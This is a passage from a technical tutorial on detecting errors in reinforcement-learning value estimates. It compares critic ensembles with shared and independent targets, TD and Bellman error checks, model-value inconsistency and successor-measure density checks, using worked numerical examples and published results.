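In the earlier case of two actions with a true value of 0 and errors of ±0.1, ordinary Q-learning overestimates the maximum by 0.05 on average. If critic A chooses the action and critic B evaluates it, the average error is zero because B's error is independent of the choice. The method also doesn't force the critics to agree. In the chain example, each would learn its value for s0 from the other's value for s1, so their estimates for s0 would be 0.63 and 0.81, which are the estimates from independent targets with the critics swapped.

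Deep critics usually train on the same stored data, so critic B may overrate the same action as critic A. The actor-critic method TD3 uses a more cautious approach, clipped double Q-learning, which computes one target from the smaller of the two critics' values for the next action and trains both critics towards it. In the two-action case, if A chooses the action, the smaller value is +0.1 with probability 3/8 and −0.1 with probability 5/8, which gives a small underestimate of −0.025 on average. "Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods", which introduced TD3, accepts this underestimate because training moves the actor towards actions that the critic overrates and away from those that it underrates.

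A third option is to use the ensemble mean in the target, as MeanQ, a variant of DQN, does. Averaging K independent errors divides their standard deviation by √K, so if the errors of ten critics each have a standard deviation of 0.1, the error of their mean has one of about 0.03. This lower noise also reduces the overestimation from taking the maximum. With two critics in the two-action case, the bias falls from 0.05 to 0.0375. However, averaging does not reduce errors that the critics share.

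### How a penalty can become a bonus

*Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) compares independent targets with a shared target equal to the ensemble's lower confidence bound (LCB), which is its mean minus its standard deviation. It studies offline learning with a fixed, deterministic policy and infinitely wide networks that differ only in their initial weights. Both methods use the LCB as their final output.

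Their result, Theorem 3.1, concerns the state-action pairs that follow each transition in the data, or "next pairs" for short. It uses these quantities:

- R lists the observed rewards.
- C is a matrix. Its entry in row p and column q gives the effect on the estimate for next pair p of raising the target for transition q by 1.
- δ_i is the part of critic i's random initial estimates that remains at the next pairs after one round of fitting.
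- B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + … + γᵗCᵗ carries values backwards through the data over t rounds.

After many rounds, apart from a term that shrinks to zero, the lower bounds are:

Independent targets: Q_LCB = B C R − √E[ (B δ_i)² ]

Shared targets: Q_LCB = B C R − B √E[ δ_i² ]

The averages are over critics, and the squares and roots apply to each entry separately. The first term, B C R, is the estimate without pessimism, so the two methods differ only in the penalty. Using independent targets means propagating each critic's deviation backwards through B before taking the standard deviation. A standard deviation cannot be negative, so the second term never raises the estimate.

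The method with shared targets applies B after taking the standard deviation. Raising a network's output for one input can lower it for another, so C, and therefore B, can have negative entries. Suppose the standard deviations from δ are 0.1 at one next pair and 0.5 at a second, the discount is 0.9, and raising the second transition's target by 1 lowers the first pair's estimate by 0.8. The shared method subtracts 0.5 from the second pair's value, which lowers that transition's target by 0.45 and raises the first pair's estimate by 0.36. Subtracting the first pair's own penalty of 0.1 leaves it with a bonus of 0.26. With independent targets, the same pair gets a penalty of √(0.1² + 0.36²), or about 0.37, if the two deviations are independent.

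Shared targets can also penalize uncertainty too heavily. If every entry of B is positive, the penalty from shared targets adds standard deviations, while the penalty from independent targets lets deviations partly cancel. For example, two independent sources of uncertainty that contribute 0.3 and 0.4 give a penalty of 0.7 with shared targets but 0.5 with independent ones. The gap widens as more steps contribute uncertainty.

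For a disagreement flag, the more important consequence of the theorem is that with shared targets, the critics' spread is just √E[δ_i²], without B. The spread then reflects how poorly the data cover this pair, but not whether the pair's value depends on something unknown further ahead. Random network distillation has the same limitation at s0.

To show that the bonus does not require infinitely wide networks, Ghasemipour and colleagues simulated critics that are linear in their inputs. Each run used 25 transitions with random 30-dimensional states and actions and a discount of 0.5. They ran 1,000 simulations and discarded those in which the values could diverge. In 221 of the rest, the shared penalty became a bonus for at least one state-action pair. This shows that the problem can occur easily, but because the states were pure noise, we can infer little about how often it arises in a real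 task. The count also does not measure how large the bonuses were or how many pairs received one.

### Testing independent targets in MSG

Ghasemipour and colleagues' offline actor-critic method, Model Standard-deviation Gradients (MSG), uses independent targets. Each critic is a separate network and trains towards r + γQ_i(s′, a′), computing Q_i with a slowly updated copy of itself. The actor's objective introduces pessimism by subtracting a multiple of the critics' standard deviation. An optional term in the critics' loss lowers the values of the policy's actions relative to the actions in the data.

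The hardest test was antmaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze and earns a reward only near the goal. The dataset contains runs along arbitrary paths, so the agent has to combine pieces of different runs, and the targets have to propagate value back over many steps. The table compares MSG with published scores for two strong offline methods, CQL and IQL.

| Maze and dataset | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
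|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

Changing only the target gives more direct evidence. Replacing MSG's independent targets with a shared minimum or a shared lower bound takes two lines of code, but both shared versions failed completely on these mazes, with either 4 or 64 critics.

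On simpler locomotion tasks, where the data resemble demonstrations of a single behaviour, the results were mixed. With four critics, the shared lower bound did worse than a single critic. The paper's main text reports that the shared minimum with four critics did about as well as MSG, but its appendix reports that it did much worse. Increasing the ensemble from 4 to 64 critics made the shared minimum significantly worse in 7 of 12 settings and did not noticeably change MSG's performance, although it had helped MSG in the large mazes.

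Training 64 separate critics ran at about a ninth of the speed of training one, so Ghasemipour and colleagues tried three cheaper designs:

- **Multi-head:** the critics are heads on shared layers, as in bootstrapped DQN.
- **MIMO (multi-input multi-output):** a single network takes several copies of the input and returns one estimate for each copy.
- **Batch ensembles:** the critics share their weight matrices, but each rescales them with its own small set of numbers.

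Sixty-four heads ran at 88% of the speed of a single critic. Batch ensembles were the best of the three designs on the locomotion tasks, but on the mazes all three failed for most settings of the two tuning parameters. Independent targets are therefore not enough if the critics share most of their weights.

These experiments measured the robot's performance but did not compare the critics' disagreement with their value errors. Because MSG's actor uses the disagreement to avoid bad actions, the results are only indirect evidence for using independent targets in an error flag.

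### Why shared conservative targets remain common

Ghasemipour and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that most methods with pessimistic ensembles use one shared target. There is a good reason to do so, because independent targets do not correct for overestimation. If the actor finds an action that one critic overrates, that critic's next target repeats the error. A shared target that takes the minimum of the critics' values limits the error as soon as one critic gives the action a lower value.

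*Robust-Ensemble Soft Actor-Critic (RE-SAC)* (Zhang, Zheng and Zhang, 2026) tested the trade-off directly by blending each critic's own estimate with the shared minimum. The agents learned online in two simulated locomotion tasks. The table gives the mean return and standard deviation over five seeds.

| Weight on the critic's own estimate | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (shared minimum) | 14,045 ± 3,087 | 4,199 ± 4,128 |
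| 0.25 | 8,929 ± 6,971 | 8,170 ± 1,977 |
| 0.5 | 5,375 ± 6,876 | 12,311 ± 3,250 |
| 0.75 | 4,564 ± 9,154 | 13,157 ± 2,978 |
| 1 (independent) | −11 ± 8 | 16,609 ± 5,711 |

The best target for one task was the worst for the other. With fully independent targets, every seed collapsed on Ant. One possible reason for the contrast with MSG is that MSG's actor subtracted four or eight standard deviations in the maze experiments, while RE-SAC's tests used at most two. Zhang and colleagues varied one setting at a time, so their results cannot show whether a more cautious actor would have prevented the collapse. Because of the collapse, a designer cannot count on getting a better flag just by switching an existing method to independent targets.

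### What the minimum deducts

Zhang and colleagues also separate the error of a minimum target into two parts:

minimum − true value = (mean − true value) − (mean − minimum)

The first bracket is the error of the ensemble mean, and the second is the clipping deduction, which is never negative. When the critics value s1 at 0.9 and 0.7, the mean error is −0.01 and the deduction is 0.1, so the minimum is 0.11 too low. Discounted by 0.9, this gives the error of −0.099 at s0. If both values were 0.2 higher, the mean error would rise to 0.19 but the deduction would still be 0.1. The deduction therefore depends on how much the critics disagree, and it corrects the mean error only when they are similar in size.

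The deduction from taking the minimum also grows with the number of critics. If the critics' errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected deduction is 0.56 standard deviations for two critics and 1.54 for ten. A minimum that works well with two critics may therefore be far too pessimistic with ten.

Zhang and colleagues found such a case in a simulated bus line, where the agent decides how long to hold each bus at a stop and passenger arrivals and traffic are random. They trained ten critics with either a shared minimum or a shared mean, using three seeds and the same type of actor. With the minimum, the critics' values were 673 too low on average, compared with 16 too high with the mean. The mean target also raised the cumulative reward in fresh evaluations by about 33,000. (Other ten-critic agents on this simulator scored around −440,000.)

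This experiment compared values with actual returns, so it is stronger evidence about value errors than a benchmark score, but it covers only one task and three seeds. Both targets are also shared between critics, so the mean was more accurate but did not preserve disagreement about later states.

### Adjusting the penalty to the disagreement

Two recent methods keep a shared target but make the size of its penalty depend on how much the critics disagree. Ensemble Std, which Soffair and Katz (2026) describe in *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, starts from the minimum and subtracts more:

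target = r + γ [ minimum − α × standard deviation ]

This is a stronger version of clipping. With two critics and a variance computed by dividing by two, it equals the mean minus (1 + α) standard deviations. For the values 0.9 and 0.7 and α = 0.2, the bracket is 0.68, so both critics learn 0.612 for s0, compared with 0.63 for the plain minimum.

Soffair and Katz tested this penalty on six simulated control tasks, with five seeds each, by adding it to TD3 and to SAC, another actor-critic method that uses a minimum. At α = 0.2, the average gain over TD3 was 18.5%. Most of it came from two tasks, Ant and HalfCheetah, where TD3's own results varied greatly between seeds. The paper reports an average gain of 18.8% over SAC, but the gains calculated from its scores for the six tasks average only about 11%. In offline tests, they added the penalty to TD3+BC, a version of TD3 that keeps the policy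 close to the data. The best average gains were 11.8% on data from untrained agents, 4.3% on data from partly trained agents and 6.5% on expert data.

Soffair and Katz also found that Ensemble Std reduced disagreement between the critics during offline training, and they interpret this as reduced uncertainty. I don't think the result supports that interpretation, because critics trained towards the same target can agree on a wrong value. The paper describes the critics as independently trained, but its algorithm gives them all the same target. Only a comparison with measured returns could show whether the errors also fell.

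Werge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics*, let the agent learn the size and sign of the adjustment:

target = r + γ [ mean + κ × disagreement ]

Disagreement here is the average absolute difference between the value estimates of pairs of critics. A negative κ makes the target pessimistic, and a positive κ makes it optimistic. After each batch of data, κ falls if the targets are mostly above the current value estimates and rises if they are mostly below. A separate parameter adjusts the values the actor uses.

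They tested the method on 14 control tasks with ten critics, 20 critic updates per environment step and ten seeds. It beat REDQ, which takes the minimum of two randomly chosen critics, on 10 of the 14. Taking the minimum over all ten critics scored lower on every task and often failed outright, with a return of 1 on Ant against 4,744 for the adaptive target. This fits the calculation above, where the deduction grows with the number of critics. The learned κ for the critics' target was usually negative, so some pessimism was useful, but the right amount differed between tasks and changed during training.

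Werge and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, κ settles at the value that cancels the average bias. For example, if the mean is 0.06 too high on average and the average disagreement is 0.2, κ should be −0.3. A single κ cannot cancel the bias in every state, and a state where all the critics agree on a wrong value gets no correction. The proof also assumes that the critics' errors are independent, which Werge and colleagues acknowledge is violated when the critics share a store of data. The method learns κ by comparing the ensemble's targets with the ensemble's own estimates, and these can match perfectly when both are wrong, as the doubled values on the chain showed.

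### Keeping a usable flag

If independent targets train stably on a task, they are the simplest choice for flagging errors. If they don't, one option is to keep the shared conservative target for the critics that train the actor and add a second ensemble only for monitoring. Each monitoring critic would evaluate the same actor using its own target. Overestimation in these critics could not affect the policy because they would not train the actor, but they would need extra computation and could still diverge.

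An option that takes less compute is to restore the propagation of uncertainty that the shared target removes. The spread of critics with a shared target mostly reflects local uncertainty, so a designer could use its square as ν in the uncertainty Bellman equation and train one more network to estimate u. If critics with a shared target have a standard deviation of 0.2 at g and zero elsewhere on the chain, this recovers the standard deviations of 0.18, 0.162 and 0.146 that independent critics would have. This method assumes that uncertainties at different steps are independent. The network for u also learns by bootstrapping, so its estimates can be wrong in the same ways as a critic's.

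## Comparing values that one agent computes by different routes

An agent with a single critic can check the critic's value estimates against the TD target, which gives a second estimate of each value. If the agent also has a learned model of its environment, it can compute more estimates by simulating several steps. But all of these estimates use the same critic, so an error that the critic makes everywhere mostly cancels when the estimates are compared.

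### The TD error as a check

Any agent that uses TD learning already computes the TD error, which reveals isolated errors in value estimates well. If the critic's estimate is 10 too high for one state and correct for the next, the average TD error at the first state is −10.

Suppose instead that the critic overrates every state by 10 in a continuing task (one that never ends) with a discount factor of 0.99. The current estimate is 10 too high and the target is 9.9 too high, so the average TD error is only −0.1. If individual TD errors have a standard deviation of 1, the agent must average about 400 independent ones before −0.1 is two standard errors from zero. The error would be easier to detect in a task with episodes, because the target at the last step of an episode is just the reward, which makes the average TD error there −10.

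In principle, the agent can recover the full error from these small signals. Fujimoto and colleagues prove this using the Bellman error, which is the critic's estimate minus the expected TD target. The value error at a state-action pair equals the average Bellman error over the pairs that the policy goes on to visit, with later visits counting less, divided by 1 − γ. Here that is 0.1 / 0.01 = 10. However, this calculation requires data from the policy itself, over several hundred steps at this discount. It is also equivalent to comparing the first estimate with the observed return, because the intermediate estimates cancel when we add up the discounted TD errors along a trajectory. A designer with enough data for this calculation could therefore measure the returns directly.

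### Bellman error as a substitute for value error

Designers usually average the squared or absolute Bellman error, which discards the signs. Fujimoto and colleagues show that this average can mislead by comparing two critics. One is too high by 1 everywhere, and the other is too high or too low by 1 at random. Both critics are equally far from the true values, but with a discount of 0.99, the average absolute Bellman error is 0.01 for the first and 1 for the second. A critic that was too high by 100 everywhere would also have an average absolute Bellman error of 1.

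The Bellman error, which is the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation, puts an upper limit on the value error only when it is measured over everything the policy visits, rather than at a single state. With a discount factor of 0.99, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 over those visits means the average absolute value error is between about 0.5 and 100. When Fujimoto and colleagues trained critics on a single trajectory of a simulated running robot, the ratio of value error to Bellman error approached both ends of this range in different cases.

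They also compared three ways to learn the value of a fixed, fully trained policy on five simulated robot tasks. Bellman residual minimisation (BRM) adjusts both sides of the Bellman equation to reduce the difference between them. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) keeps the target fixed and adjusts only the current estimate, as TD learning does. The Monte Carlo method fits the observed returns. When trained on a million transitions from the policy itself, BRM had the lowest Bellman error and usually the highest value error.

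The contrast was sharper with off-policy data. The table gives results for the noisiest datasets, in which half the actions were random and the rest had added noise. The Bellman errors are mean squares, and the value errors are fractions of the average true value.

| Task | BRM, Bellman error | BRM, value error | FQE, Bellman error | FQE, value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
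| Hopper | 0.23 | 0.63 | 169.78 | 0.22 |
| Walker2d | 0.26 | 0.43 | 35.38 | 0.21 |
| Ant | 0.35 | 0.56 | 343.37 | 0.30 |
| Humanoid | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

On Humanoid, the Bellman error of Bellman residual minimization (BRM) was almost 7,000 times smaller than that of fitted Q evaluation (FQE), but its value error was six times larger. The noisy test data lacked transitions that the policy would go on to produce, and without those, many incorrect value functions satisfy the Bellman equation. Randomness cannot explain the result, because both the simulator and the policy were deterministic. Overfitting to individual transitions cannot explain it either, because Fujimoto and colleagues computed the errors on a separate test set.

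However, the Bellman error correlated strongly with the value error among critics trained by the same algorithm and evaluated on the policy's own data. A rise in TD error during one training run may therefore be a useful warning, even though comparing the TD errors of critics trained in different ways is not. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) shows that using these errors to choose between value functions generally requires stricter conditions than estimating each policy's return does, but that the method is easier to tune in practice, for example by cross-validation.

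### Two quantities called the TD error

A designer who logs TD errors should also check which quantity the log contains. Rojas and Lee distinguish the explicit TD error, which is the target minus the current estimate, from the implicit TD error, which is the change in the estimate after an update, divided by the step size. The two are equal when the estimates are stored in a table. For example, if the step size is 0.1 and the explicit error is 0.5, the estimate rises by 0.05, so the implicit error is 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5.

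For a critic that is linear in its features, the implicit error equals the explicit error times the squared length of the feature vector. With the features (1, 2), the squared length is 5, so an explicit error of 0.5 becomes an implicit error of 2.5. Training on batches makes the two errors differ more, because the update for each example also changes the estimates for the others. In neural networks, no simple formula relates them. Rojas and Lee measured the difference on a pendulum task and on the Atari game *Breakout*, with four runs of each. The difference was larger for the more complex network in both tasks and shrank as learning converged.

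The explicit error is the right one for a consistency check because it compares two estimates of the same value. The implicit error also depends on the features and the optimiser, but it can be better for other purposes. When Rojas and Lee used the TD error to update a running estimate of the average reward in *Breakout*, the explicit version could make the estimate diverge, and the implicit version reduced this problem.

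### The implicit value ensemble

A learned model allows checks that look more than one step ahead. Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, start from a state s, simulate k steps of the policy in the model, and add the critic's value for the state they reach:

V_k(s) = r₁ + γ r₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹ r_k + γᵏ V(s_k)

Here r₁ to r_k are the predicted rewards and s_k is the predicted state after k steps. V_0 is the critic's estimate, and as k grows, V_k depends more on the model. If the model and the critic are both exactly right, every V_k is the same. Filos and colleagues call the set of estimates for k from 0 to n an implicit value ensemble and use its standard deviation as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. One simulated trajectory supplies all the estimates, so the check adds little computation for an agent that already plans with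 its model.

On the four-state chain, the critic with doubled values (1.458, 1.62, 1.8 and 2) has learned the three moves but has no data on the reward at g. Suppose the model has no data on this reward either, predicts that it is 0.5, and treats g as the end of the episode. From s0, the estimates for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are all 1.458, because the critic satisfies the Bellman equation for all three moves. With k = 4, the rollout includes the model's predicted reward, and the estimate is 0.729 × 0.5 = 0.36. The standard deviation of the estimates is zero if the ensemble stops at k = 3 and 0.44 if it includes k = 4. As with separate critics, the check works only because the critic and the model make different predictions where neither has data.

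Filos and colleagues point out that each estimate combines the model and the critic in a different way, and that many agents also train the estimates on different targets. The estimates still share all their parameters, unlike the separate critics of an explicit ensemble. In a random environment, simulated trajectories also vary by chance, which adds aleatoric noise to the spread of the estimates. To reduce this noise, the designer can average many trajectories or use a model that predicts expected rewards and values directly. With a model that predicts expectations, Filos and colleagues found only minor differences between using one sampled sequence of actions and averaging over 100.

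### Tests on grids, games and a walking robot

The simplest test used a 5 × 5 grid with no rewards, so the true value of every cell was zero. Filos and colleagues collected 500 steps from a random policy and excluded all transitions into or out of the top-left cell. They then trained one table of values and one model, both randomly initialized. The value estimates were more spread out in the unvisited cell than in the visited ones, and with rollouts of up to 20 steps, the pattern resembled that of an explicit ensemble. They showed only one run and rescaled each map to the range 0 to 1, so the result can't be used to choose a threshold.

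A larger test used five games from Procgen, a collection of games with automatically generated levels. Muesli, an agent that learns a critic and a model together, trained for 100 million frames on a limited number of levels and then played levels it had not seen. The spread was low on the training levels and higher on the new ones. With more training levels, the spread on new levels fell and the agent's scores on them improved. A measure of epistemic uncertainty should behave this way, but the test compared the spread with level novelty and the agent's scores, not with value errors in individual states.

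In the Procgen test, Filos and colleagues added fixed random prior networks, with a scale of 5, to the model's reward and value outputs, so some of the diversity among the estimates came from these networks. They also computed the spread over k = 1 to 5, which leaves out the critic's direct estimate at k = 0. The test therefore does not show how well the spread would work for an agent without the added networks, or how well this check would detect an error that only the direct estimate contains.

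The third test used the spread to guide exploration. A simulated two-legged robot earns up to 1 per step for standing tall and moving forward. Filos and colleagues set every reward below a threshold to zero, so a higher threshold makes rewards harder to find. The baseline was Dreamer, an agent that trains its policy inside a learned model. The other versions chose actions by planning in that model, and some added a bonus for disagreement. The table shows the mean return and standard error over three runs. The maximum return is 1,000.

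| Agent | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 720 ± 10 | 570 ± 60 | 80 ± 50 |
| Dreamer with planning alone | 540 ± 30 | 240 ± 50 | 40 ± 30 |
| Implicit ensemble, mean only | 860 ± 40 | 690 ± 70 | 210 ± 60 |
| Implicit ensemble, mean plus spread | 1,000 ± 0 | 1,000 ± 0 | 330 ± 70 |
| Explicit value ensemble, mean plus spread | 1,000 ± 0 | 980 ± 10 | 280 ± 50 |
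| Explicit model ensemble, mean plus spread | 910 ± 20 | 730 ± 40 | 210 ± 60 |

At a threshold of 0.3, planning alone made Dreamer worse. Averaging over k raised the return to 690, and adding the spread raised it to 1,000, so the disagreement itself seems to have helped. The implicit ensemble did about as well as the explicit value ensemble without training extra critics. Three runs are too few to tell their scores apart at a threshold of 0.5.

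Like the earlier exploration results, these are only indirect evidence that the spread can flag errors. A further weakness is that Dreamer trains its critic only on rollouts from the learned model, so the critic tends to reproduce the model's mistakes. Where it does, the spread will be small even though the value is wrong.

### The constant error again

Suppose that the critic again overestimates the value of every state by 10, in a continuing task with a discount of 0.99, and that the model is perfect. The simulated rewards are then correct, so the only error in V_k comes from the critic's value at the end of the rollout, which the formula multiplies by 0.99ᵏ. The errors for k from 0 to 5 are 10, 9.90, 9.80, 9.70, 9.61 and 9.51, and their standard deviation, dividing by the number of estimates, is about 0.17. If the critic instead overestimates only the value of the starting state by 10,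 and the rollout never returns to that state, only the estimate for k = 0 is wrong and the standard deviation is 3.7.

Lengthening the rollouts increases the spread only gradually. Using every k from 0 to 20 raises the spread to 0.55, and halving the critic's error takes a rollout of 69 steps. A learned model is unlikely to stay accurate for that long. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extended rollouts to 100 steps on a simulated hopping robot. The predictions spread out widely under a standard method that continues regardless of the model's uncertainty, but the paper's own method kept them consistent for much longer. In another experiment by Filos and colleagues, on a simplified version of *Breakout*, the five-step estimate was evidently the least reliable on its own. An agent trained on it scored 4.2, compared with 13.8 for the one-step estimate and 22.0 for the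 average over k.

More accurate predictions of future states may not solve the problem either. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) compared several learned models on a navigation task. One had about half the ten-step prediction error of another (roughly 0.72 against 1.47), but the agent earned statistically indistinguishable rewards with the two. A third model also predicted better than the one with an error of 1.47, but the agent earned clearly less with it. For a value check, the important errors are those that change the predicted rewards or the value of the final state, and an average over all predicted quantities can hide them.

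An inaccurate model can produce the same disagreement as an inaccurate critic. If the critic is perfect but the model predicts every reward 0.1 too low, the errors for k from 0 to 5 are 0, −0.10, −0.20, −0.30, −0.39 and −0.49. These are the earlier errors with 10 subtracted from each, so the spread is again 0.17. If the critic is 10 too high and the model predicts every reward 0.1 too high, every V_k is exactly 10 too high and the spread is zero.

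### Training the model and critic to agree

Because the true model and the true values agree, a designer may be tempted to train the learned ones until they do too. Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Consistent Models and Values*, tested this idea. An older method, Dyna, trains the critic on simulated experience but leaves the model to learn from real data alone. Self-consistency training changes both. At each simulated step, it compares the critic's value for the current state with the predicted reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and reduces the difference in one of three ways:

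- **Residual:** adjust both sides, as BRM does.
- **Direct:** hold the target fixed and adjust the value of the current simulated state. After the first step, that state is itself a prediction, so the update also changes the model of how states follow one another. It never changes the predicted rewards.
- **Reverse:** hold the current value fixed and adjust the target, including the predicted reward.

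The choice of update matters if the critic's values are all 10 too high. A residual or reverse update can remove the inconsistency by raising the predicted rewards by 0.1, which makes the model wrong as well. The direct update avoids this because it leaves the reward model to learn from real rewards. Farquhar and colleagues describe a more extreme solution that is perfectly consistent but useless, in which the model predicts zero reward everywhere and every value is zero. All their methods therefore keep the ordinary losses on real data and add the consistency loss.

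In small random environments with 20 states, the direct update reduced value errors faster than Dyna. The residual update did not help, and the reverse update was harmful. Farquhar and colleagues then added each update to a variant of Muesli and tested it on five Atari games and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The direct update learned faster than the baseline in all but one of these environments, while the residual update performed poorly. The researchers suspect it reached a degenerate consistent solution but did not confirm this. On all 57 Atari games, a tuned version of the direct update modestly improved the median score. It also beat the baseline at Go on a 9 × 9 board.

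Training for consistency can therefore improve an agent, but it can also spread errors. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the initial reward model in the small environments, the direct update lost its advantage more quickly than Dyna did. A bad reward model damages only the critic in Dyna, but in self-consistency training it also damages the predicted transitions, which then damage the critic further. The results also got worse when the simulated rollouts were longer than about five steps, the length over which the model was trained on real data.

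### Enforcing a condition or monitoring it

Agreement is evidence of accuracy only if inaccurate estimates would often disagree. As an invented example, suppose that without consistency training, 95% of accurate estimates and 40% of inaccurate ones pass a check. A pass then multiplies the odds that an estimate is accurate by 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4. If consistency training raises these rates to 99% and 90%, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.1. The comparison of BRM and FQE shows the same effect in practice. BRM trained directly on the Bellman error, and its tiny Bellman errors were almost no help in judging its value errors.

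A failed check is still informative after such training. In the invented example, accurate estimates now fail 1% of the time and inaccurate ones 10%, so a failure multiplies the odds of inaccuracy by ten. But the check now catches only 10% of inaccurate estimates, down from 60%. At the extreme, a network built so that its distances always obey the triangle inequality can never fail a check of that inequality.

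Filos and colleagues argue for monitoring inconsistency instead of training the agent to reduce it. Their critic and model learn from real data, and the agent uses inconsistency to decide where to collect more. Any consistency it then gains comes from learning about the environment, which avoids the degenerate solutions. This argument fits Muesli better than Dreamer, whose critic is already trained to be consistent with the model. It also applies only if the agent can collect new data, which an offline agent cannot do.

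Enforcing consistency and monitoring it overlap, because TD learning itself trains the critic to reduce the TD error on its data. Measuring the TD error on held-out transitions avoids the most obvious overfitting, but the results for BRM show that this does not detect errors that neighbouring states share. Self-consistency training makes the problem worse in states the agent has never visited. Farquhar and colleagues found that the direct update did considerably worse when it replayed the agent's real actions in the model than when it sampled new ones. Much of its benefit thus came from trajectories that had no matching real outcomes to reveal a consistent mistake.

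As with shared targets, a designer who wants both faster learning and a working check could keep a separate critic only for monitoring. This critic would learn only from real transitions, and the designer would compare its values with those of the main agent, whose model and critic train to agree with each other. The monitoring critic and the main agent would still learn from the same recorded rewards, but the consistency loss could no longer remove a disagreement by changing both sides of the comparison.

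## Checking value against the density of future states

To detect an error that the critic makes in every state, an agent needs a second value estimate that doesn't use the critic's output. It can get one by predicting which states it will visit and adding up the rewards there. If the critic is 10 too high in every state, and the predicted visits and rewards are right, the two estimates will differ by 10.

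### Value as a sum over future states

The successor measure M(s, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ when the agent starts in s and follows a given policy:

M(s, s′) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s′ | s₀ = s)

The start counts as a visit at t = 0. To get from visits to value, note that the expected reward at step t is the sum over states of P(sₜ = s′) r(s′). Discounting these rewards, adding them over time and regrouping them by state gives

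V(s) = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ′ P(sₜ = s′) r(s′) = Σₛ′ M(s, s′) r(s′)

*Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (Blier, Tallec and Ollivier, 2021) writes this as V = MR and extends it to continuous spaces. M depends on the policy and the environment but not on the rewards. For the four-state chain, M is a small table.

| Start | Visits to s0 | Visits to s1 | Visits to s2 | Visits to g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
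| s0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| s1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| s2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| g | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only g has a reward, so the value of s0 is 0.729 × 1 = 0.729. If a critic outputs 0.85, the gap is 0.121, and a threshold of 0.1 flags the estimate. The mismatch means that at least one of the critic, the learned M and the reward function is wrong, but it doesn't show which.

Differences in convention can cause false alarms here too. *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues, 2024) multiplies M by 1 − γ to make it a probability distribution, which turns 0.729 into 0.0729, and divides by 1 − γ when computing the value. *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that some earlier work counts visits from the next state onwards, which would make M(s0, g) 0.81.

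In a task that never ends, each row of M must add up to 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when the discount is 0.99. A designer can check this total without any rewards. It matters for the value check because a row that adds up to 105 overstates the value by 5 if every reward is 1. (The row for s0 on the chain adds up to only 3.439 because the episode ends.)

### Learning the successor measure

Each column of M is the value function for a task that pays 1 in one target state and nothing elsewhere. An agent can therefore learn M by TD. After a move from s to s′, it updates the entry for every target state x:

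M(s, x) ← M(s, x) + α [ 1(s = x) + γ M(s′, x) − M(s, x) ]

The term 1(s = x) is 1 if s is the target and 0 otherwise. The check can be worthless when the estimates are stored in tables and rewards are deterministic. Blier and colleagues prove that, in this case, learning M by TD and then multiplying by the rewards is the same as learning V by TD. If the two value estimates start out equal and use the same transitions and step size, they agree after every update, even when both are wrong. If they start out different, they differ only as two members of an ensemble would. The equivalence does not hold for neural networks, which generalise between target states, so a density network and a critic can make different mistakes.

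In a continuous space, the agent almost never returns to exactly the same state, so a designer trains a network to output a density m(s, s′), which is M(s, s′) divided by how common s′ is in the data. The value is then the average of m(s, s′) r(s′) over the states s′ in the data. If each of the four states on the chain makes up a quarter of the data, m(s0, g) is 0.729 / 0.25 = 2.916, and the average is again 0.729. In the update of Blier and colleagues, each transition from s to s′ raises m(s, s) and moves m(s, x) towards γm(s′, x), where x is a state drawn at random from the data. M therefore improves with every step, without waiting for the agent to reach a target by chance, even if no reward has yet appeared in the data.

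Another approach, contrastive classification, trains a classifier to tell real future states from random ones. A positive example pairs s with a state the agent reached t steps later, where t has probability (1 − γ)γᵗ. A negative example pairs s with a random state from the data. If positive and negative examples are equally common, the ideal classifier's odds for a pair (s, s′) equal (1 − γ)m(s, s′). For example, an output of 0.8 means odds of 4, which gives a density m(s, s′) of 40 when γ = 0.9. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, describe classification as the most widely adopted way to estimate a ratio of two distributions, though regression also works.

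A classifier trained on observed future states has no bootstrapped target, so its errors should resemble the critic's errors less than those of a density learned by TD would. However, it needs long unbroken trajectories, and it estimates the density under the policy that collected them, so the critic it is compared with must evaluate that same policy. Classifiers that bootstrap, such as C-learning, can evaluate other policies, but their errors are less independent of the critic's.

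### Forward-backward representations

A density over pairs of states is a large object to learn. Touati and Ollivier (2021) proposed a compact form in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, the forward-backward (FB) representation:

m(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′)

F describes what follows a state and action, and B describes how the agent can reach a state. Both are vectors of d numbers. The vector z selects a policy, which takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. Given a reward function, the agent sets z to the average of r(s′)B(s′) over the data and estimates Q as F(s, a, z) · z. The agent needs no further training, and if F and B are exact, the policy is optimal for that reward.

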